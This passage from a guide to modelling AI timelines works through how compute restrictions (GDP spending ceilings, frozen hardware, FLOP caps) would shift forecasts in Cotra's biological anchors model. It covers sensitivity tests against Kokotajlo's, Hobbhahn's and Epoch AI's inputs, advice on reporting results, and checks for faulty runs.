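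Full dependence also changes how the delay is calculated. Removing one OOM of compute eventually removes some algorithmic progress too, but recovering the compute restores that progress in the same proportion. The delay in years is then one divided by the annual growth in affordable compute, measured in OOMs, however fast algorithms had been improving. This gives 3.7 years before 2042 and 7.5 years afterwards. For the period after 2042, the estimated delay from losing one OOM therefore ranges from 1.6 years, if algorithms improve threefold a year independently of compute, to 7.5 years under full dependence.

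The best value of s depends on the policy. A quota on chips or a moratorium on data centres reduces the compute for experiments as well as for the largest runs, so a high value is reasonable. A cap on individual training runs can leave experiments almost untouched, because final runs use only a small part of a company's research compute, and a company that couldn't enlarge them could run more small experiments instead. Algorithms that work best at large scale would still lose some of their benefit under such a cap, so s should be low but not zero.

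An analyst can also use ranges for the rate and s instead of single values. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for using single figures for algorithmic progress and hardware prices, which made the forecast overconfident. The analyst can draw a rate, a maximum gain and a value of s from their ranges, use them in both the baseline and the restricted run, and repeat this many times. The spread of the differences between the paired runs is the uncertainty in the policy's effect.

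## Testing the result against different compute requirements

All the estimates so far use Cotra's requirements distribution, the most subjective input in the model. With a different distribution, a restriction that lowered the probability by twenty percentage points might not lower it at all, even though developers would lose the same amount of compute.

### The probability between two amounts of compute

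If F is the probability that a given amount of effective compute is enough, a restriction changes the forecast for year t by

effect(t) = F(unrestricted compute in year t) − F(restricted compute in year t)

The policy reduces the probability that developers can afford to train transformative AI (TAI) by the probability that the compute requirement lies between the amounts they can afford with and without the policy. If the requirement is below both amounts, developers can afford to train TAI despite the policy, and if it is above both, they couldn't have afforded it anyway.

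For example, a ceiling of 0.1% of GDP lowers effective compute in 2050 from about 10³⁴·⁸ to 10³³·⁸ FLOP. Suppose an analyst represents the compute requirement with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If the curve is centred on 10³⁴ FLOP, the ceiling lowers the probability of meeting the requirement by 2050 from 80% to 43%. If it is centred on 10³¹ or 10³⁷ FLOP, the ceiling lowers that probability by less than two percentage points.

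Cotra's distribution is much wider, so the results change more gradually. The template has a row for moving each hypothesis's distribution up or down by a chosen number of OOM. Moving all six by the same amount in the simplified model gives these probabilities by 2050:

| Requirements compared with Cotra's | Unrestricted | Ceiling of 0.1% of GDP | Hardware frozen in 2025 | Cap of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
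| 6 OOM lower | 82% | 78% | 68% | 45% |
| 3 OOM lower | 68% | 62% | 48% | 22% |
| Unchanged | 48% | 40% | 24% | 7% |
| 3 OOM higher | 24% | 17% | 8% | 1% |

The ceiling removes between four and eight points, while the cap removes between 23 and 46. The cap has its largest effect when compute requirements are three orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's, because more of the distribution then lies between the capped and unrestricted amounts of compute.

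The effect of compute limits depends on the width of the distribution of compute requirements as well as its centre. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that the highest and lowest hypotheses roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast. The same is true in the simplified model, where giving the medium-horizon hypothesis the whole 90% weight raises the probability by 2050 from 48% to 49%. But the limits then reduce that probability by more. The ceiling removes 12 percentage points instead of eight, and frozen hardware removes 32 instead of 24.

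Cotra told Filan that many people expected advanced AI either any day now or in about 70 years, which gives their forecasts two peaks. She thought a single, broader peak made more sense given how little anyone knew. Under a two-peaked forecast, a restriction might have no effect for decades, because the compute available with and without it would fall in the gap between the peaks.

Smaller disagreements about the distribution have little effect on the result. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* centres the short-horizon hypothesis on 10³² FLOP and the long-horizon hypothesis on 10³⁷ FLOP, both an order of magnitude away from the medians in Cotra's report. It also weights the hypotheses differently from the report. With Epoch AI's figures, the simplified model gives a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and the ceiling lowers that by nine percentage points.

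### Why the requirement is so uncertain

The range of horizon lengths that Cotra considered plausible makes the requirement uncertain by about eight OOM on its own.

For the size of the network, Cotra assumes ten times the brain's computation, which is the net result of two adjustments. A transformative model doesn't need to do everything a brain does, which might save one order of magnitude. But the things people design are often a couple of orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and cost more to make.

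That estimate is uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude. It assumes that each connection between brain cells performs one to ten operations when it fires, about once a second, and that processes inside the cells add little computation. Critics mostly object that an organ as impressive as the brain must do more computation somewhere. Carlsmith examined many places where this extra computation might occur and found most of them implausible.

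The number of parameters is even more uncertain. Cotra assumed that a network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, and must process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second to keep up with human speech and reactions. A network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second could therefore have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. The amount of training data scales with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, so this four-OOM range in parameters produces a 3.2-OOM range in training compute.

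In Cotra's model, the number of parameters also rises in proportion to the network's computation. A network one-tenth the size needs a tenth of the computation per data point and about a sixth of the data points, which lowers the training requirement by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

### Kokotajlo's median of 2030

In an online discussion of Hadshar's assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo called the requirements distribution by far the most important input. He wrote that when he kept Cotra's other inputs but used a distribution he found reasonable, the median was about 2030. He added that a distribution more extreme than Cotra's could push the date as late as anyone liked.

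With the template's spending and hardware assumptions and a three-year halving time for algorithms, effective compute in 2030 is about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Kokotajlo's median requirement must therefore have been around that figure, close to the median of Cotra's lifetime hypothesis. Capping spending at 0.1% of GDP would not delay his median date, because spending doesn't reach the cap until 2035. Freezing hardware in 2025 would delay it by 2.4 years.

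Hadshar agreed that the distribution was more subjective than the other inputs and mattered more. But she said that the others, while they might be negligible for Kokotajlo, mattered a great deal to anyone who accepted Cotra's distribution. With that distribution, the superforecasters' inputs would move the median from about 2050 to about 2090. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* also notes that if the requirement is low enough, even the superforecasters' inputs are consistent with TAI arriving very soon.

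"Rounding error" is a slight overstatement, because with a requirement of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the superforecasters' inputs move the date from 2030 to about 2035. Another participant similarly argued that Kokotajlo's own date would be noticeably later if spending hardly grew, but added that forecasters who believed in such a low requirement would probably also expect more spending. An analyst who tests a low requirement should therefore consider raising the unrestricted spending path as well.

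A narrower distribution, with little probability below present levels of compute, represents Kokotajlo's view better than moving Cotra's whole distribution down. To put the 50% date in 2030, all six hypotheses would have to move down by about 6.6 OOM. The simplified model would then give a 35% chance that the training runs of 2025 were already large enough for TAI, which they did not produce. Removing that part of the distribution and scaling up the rest lowers the probability of TAI by 2030 from 50% to about 22%.

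Outsiders can't check the claim directly. When a reader asked for the reasoning behind 2030, Kokotajlo had no full write-up, only a short summary from 2021 and some posts on narrower points. Years later, he recalled adjusting every parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet until it seemed right to him, which doesn't test the effect of changing the requirements alone. A critic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, though they still played a central part. An analyst can avoid the suspicion of fitting the inputs to an intuition by choosing the distributions before estimating the policy's effect.

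### Hobbhahn's rerun

Marius Hobbhahn published a more detailed test in 2022. He first listed his disagreements with Cotra's report, then changed the model to match them. He said he would have argued for later dates if his disagreements had implied them. His best guess gave a median of 2036, with a 10% chance by about 2025 and a 75% chance by 2052.

Putting his changes into the simplified model one at a time shows which of them matter:

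| Input | Cotra | Hobbhahn | 50% date if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's computation compared with the brain | 10 times | about a third | 2041 |
| Halving time of compute required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 2047 |
| Weight on lifetime hypothesis | 5% | 10% | 2048, with all the weights changed |
| Weight on short, medium and long horizons | 20%, 30%, 15% | 24%, 35%, 17% | |
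| Weight on genome and evolution hypotheses | 10% each | 1% and 3% | |
| Price halving time | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2053 |
| All of the above | | | 2036 |

The unchanged model reaches 50% in 2051, so the smaller network accounts for ten of the fifteen years. It is 1.5 OOM smaller than Cotra's, which lowers the training requirement by 2.7 OOM under the three neural-network hypotheses. The change in hardware prices makes the date later.

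Hobbhahn's inputs also change the estimated effects of policies. A spending ceiling of 0.1% of GDP delays the 50% date by about eight months, compared with about five years under Cotra's inputs. Freezing hardware in 2025 delays it from 2036 to 2041, whereas the same freeze under Cotra's inputs keeps the probability below 50% for the rest of the century. The ceiling still lowers the probability by 2050 from 74% to 68%, almost as many percentage points as under Cotra's inputs. Developers would already have passed the median compute requirement by 2036, but the ceiling would still affect when they reach much of the upper half of the distribution.

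Hobbhahn's best guess described only the model's output. His independent impression, which also allowed for wars, pandemics and other things the model leaves out, had a median of about 2041. He also gave an aggressive version with a median of about 2032. In December 2023 he wrote that even the aggressive version now looked too slow, and that his median was 2030 or earlier.

A related model by Epoch AI estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of comparisons with the brain. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, its default inputs give a median of 2036 and a 70% probability by 2050. The defaults extrapolate past trends and don't represent the overall view of Epoch AI's staff. The model also uses newer data on spending, hardware and algorithms than Cotra's, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the compute requirements alone.

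### Single numbers for uncertain inputs

Cotra gives a distribution for the compute required, but a single path each for spending and hardware prices, and one rate of algorithmic progress per hypothesis. Matthew Barnett's main objection, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, was that the final forecast therefore leaves out uncertainty about spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. He thought people should be moderately uncertain about each.

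Barnett also thought the central estimate for hardware was too optimistic. He gave a 20% chance that the price of compute would start falling robustly faster within twenty years and continue at that pace for another thirty, and so an 80% chance that hardware would miss the milestones in Cotra's forecast. Both corrections together would make the forecast wider and later. Before 2020, Barnett had believed that advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and Cotra's report didn't change his view much.

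The simplified model gives a rough estimate of the missing uncertainty. If the price of compute halves every 1.7 to 4.1 years and algorithms gain 0.10 to 0.48 OOM per year, then by 2050 the range for hardware is 2.6 OOM wide and the range for algorithms is 9.4 OOM wide, assuming algorithmic gains have no maximum. If these are independent 90% intervals, the standard deviation for each hypothesis rises from 3 OOM to about 4.2, with uncertainty about algorithms contributing nearly as much as uncertainty about the requirement itself.

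A reader replied to Barnett that more uncertainty also makes very early dates more likely, and so should raise the probability of TAI by 2030. It does, but only slightly, because uncertainty about growth rates takes time to build up, and the standard deviation in 2030 is only about 3.1 OOM. Faster average progress would raise the early probabilities far more than wider ranges around the same average would.

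The inputs shouldn't all vary independently. Barnett expected slow hardware progress to slow algorithmic progress too, since researchers would have less computing power for testing ideas, though he accepted that they would also be under more pressure to innovate.

Another participant in the discussion argued that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles roughly every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double, so by around 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year. Someone replied that each new factory also makes far more chips than earlier ones did, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady. The first participant, who worked in the industry, doubted that companies could switch to smaller factories without losing much of this advantage. An analyst who accepts the first participant's argument should pair slow economic growth with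 slow hardware progress when drawing inputs.

### Three requirements and two rates of algorithmic progress

Fixing the compute requirement at a single value makes it easier to see when each restriction matters. The next table uses 10³¹ FLOP (Cotra's median for short horizons), 10³⁴ FLOP (a little below the median for medium horizons) and 10³⁷ FLOP (Epoch AI's central value for long horizons). Slow algorithmic progress halves the compute required every three years. Fast progress, which is closer to recent measurements, cuts it to a third every year.

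Each cell gives the first year that begins with enough effective compute, followed by the delay from the baseline in years.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Algorithms | Baseline | Ceiling of 0.1% of GDP | Hardware frozen in 2025 | Cap of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | Slow | 2037 | 2038 (1.0) | 2043 (5.9) | 2075 (38) |
| 10³⁴ | Slow | 2047 | 2051 (4.3) | 2070 (22.8) | after 2100 |
| 10³⁷ | Slow | 2060 | 2064 (4.3) | 2096 (36.5) | after 2100 |
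| 10³¹ | Fast | 2031 | 2031 (0) | 2033 (1.1) | 2036 (4.6) |
| 10³⁴ | Fast | 2035 | 2035 (0) | 2037 (1.9) | 2042 (6.9) |
| 10³⁷ | Fast | 2039 | 2040 (0.9) | 2042 (2.7) | 2049 (9.2) |

To calculate a cell, the analyst adds up growth until it closes the gap between starting compute and the requirement. In 2025 the baseline has 10²⁶·⁶ FLOP, so a requirement of 10³⁴ is 7.4 OOM away. With slow algorithms, effective compute grows by 0.37 OOM a year and gains 6.4 OOM by early 2042, when spending reaches 1% of GDP. Growth then slows to 0.23 OOM a year, so the remaining 1.0 OOM takes about four more years, until mid-2046. With fast algorithms, effective compute grows by 0.75 OOM a year and closes the whole gap in just under ten years.

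The lower ceiling causes no delay in two of the three fast cases, because developers reach the requirement before spending reaches the ceiling. Freezing hardware always causes some delay because the freeze takes effect at once, but fast algorithms shorten the delay for 10³⁴ FLOP from almost 23 years to less than two.

When developers already have almost enough compute, policies that slow growth have even less effect. Suppose the requirement is 10²⁸ FLOP and algorithms improve quickly. In the baseline, developers meet it in late 2026. Freezing hardware in 2025 delays them by about four months, and the lower ceiling doesn't delay them. The cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below the template's largest run for 2025, delays them by 2.3 years. A government would have to cut training runs well below their present size to cause a long delay in this situation.

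The cap could start as late as 2027 without changing any date in its column, because only the compute available in a given year counts. The same delay would change the hardware column, because chip prices would fall for two more years before being frozen.

Several simplifications affect the table:

- Algorithmic gains have no maximum. For 10³⁴ FLOP, Cotra's maximum of 3 OOM under the medium-horizon hypothesis would keep developers with frozen hardware from reaching the requirement this century, even with fast algorithms. The fast baseline would move from 2035 to 2042, and the lower ceiling would delay it by more than six years instead of not at all.
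- Algorithms improve at the same rate under every restriction. If progress depended entirely on growth in compute, it would stop under the cap, and developers would never reach any of the three requirements.
- Gains start in 2025. Counting threefold yearly progress from 2020 would bring the fast baselines forward by about three years.
- Cotra's own halving time for the medium-horizon hypothesis is two years rather than three, which would move the slow baseline for 10³⁴ FLOP from 2047 to 2043. Her revised 2022 price of compute would have about the same effect by itself.
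- Spending stops abruptly at the ceiling, and TAI arrives as soon as one developer can pay for the training run.

### Reporting the result

A policymaker needs both the change in probability and the delay because they measure different things. In Hobbhahn's version of the model, the ceiling lowers the probability by 2050 by six or seven percentage points but delays the 50% date by only eight months. Someone who saw only the drop in probability would think the policy had about the same effect as in Cotra's version, while someone who saw only the delay might think it had almost none.

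To avoid picking the year with the largest effect, the analyst should choose the dates before running the model. Open Philanthropy's interest in 2036, for example, came from a 2016 post by Karnofsky that gave at least a 10% chance of TAI within twenty years. Including one date before the restriction takes effect is also useful, because the difference at that date should be zero.

A report on the 0.1% ceiling could read like this:

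With Cotra's requirements and slow algorithmic progress, the ceiling lowers the probability that someone can afford to train TAI by 2040 from 28% to 23%, and by 2050 from 48% to 40%. The probability reaches 50% about five years later than it would without the ceiling. With Hobbhahn's inputs, the probability by 2050 falls from 74% to 68%, and the delay is about eight months. If the requirement is instead a single value between 10³¹ and 10³⁷ FLOP, the delay ranges from zero to 4.3 years, depending mostly on how fast algorithms improve.

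These are results for chosen cases, so the range of delays isn't a confidence interval. To get one, the analyst can use the paired random draws from the previous section and record the change in probability and the delay for each pair. The draws should vary the position of the requirements distribution as well as the growth rates. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the recorded differences give a 90% interval for the policy's effect. Subtracting the ends of two separate forecast intervals would give a much wider range, because most of the uncertainty in the baseline also affects the restricted run.

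A few very long delays can dominate the average. If the six cases in the table were equally likely, frozen hardware would cause an average delay of almost 12 years, although the median is 4.3 years and four of the six delays are shorter than six years. Under a FLOP cap, some runs don't reach the requirement by 2100. The analyst should report the share of these runs, because leaving them out would make the strictest policies look weaker than they are.

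Rounding to whole years can also distort the delay. With fast algorithms and a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, developers with frozen hardware are 1% short at the start of 2032, so a yearly spreadsheet gives 2033. The baseline date is 2031, so the delay appears to be two years when it is 1.1. The analyst should interpolate between years to find when each case meets the requirement before subtracting.

RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that decision-makers make too little use of forecasts, partly because they can't see from a bare probability what their choices would change. This is a reason to present the baseline and the policy together. The researchers recommend asking how a forecast changes under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They also want influential compute-based models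 to be tested with open sensitivity analyses and compared with actual outcomes. An analyst can follow this advice by publishing every input, with its latest observed value where there is one, next to the results.

Karnofsky's argument in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* bears on how precisely to word the result. He argues that the model is better at ruling out extreme views than at picking a year, because it ignores factors that are almost certain to matter. He gave a 50% probability of TAI by 2060 but could sympathise with anything from 25% to 75%. For 2036, he accepted figures from 10% to 50%.

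His ranges don't apply when compute is restricted. He was confident about 2060 mainly because compute would be so plentiful by then that developers could afford almost any training run they might need. With frozen hardware, the largest training run in 2060 would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP instead of 4.5 × 10³³. The analyst would have to argue for new bounds, which should probably be wider because nobody has seen AI development under such a restriction.

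### Signs of a bad run

Some errors give plausible probabilities, so the analyst should look at the yearly paths of spending, prices and effective compute before trusting the totals.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Changing an input makes no difference in any year | The input never binds, like the GDP ceiling when spending follows the superforecasters' path |
| The baseline's largest run for 2026 costs tens of billions of dollars | The analyst entered a company's total compute spending instead of the cost of one run |
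| The policy has an effect before it starts | The two runs differ in something else, often the starting price of compute |
| A cap raises the probability in some years | The formula replaces affordable compute with the cap instead of taking the smaller of the two |
| Faster algorithms make the delay longer | Algorithms reach their maximum gains early |
| The model gives a high probability to compute that developers have already used | The analyst moved the requirements down without trimming the lower end |
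| The probability jumps from near zero to near 100% within a few years | The requirements distribution is too narrow |
| The probability passes 90% well before 2100 | The chance that all six hypotheses are too low is still at the template's zero |

The template's baseline contradicts present spending, but its errors in spending and in the price of compute nearly cancel, so it can still be used to study a limit on FLOP. For a limit on dollars, the analyst should correct both inputs first. Otherwise, the model will predict too early a date for when the limit starts to matter.

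The analyst can catch several of these mistakes with two quick runs. Setting the restriction to its baseline value should give a difference of zero in every year. If affordable compute and algorithms both stay at their 2025 levels, and the weights don't change over time, the probability should stay at its 2025 level until 2100.
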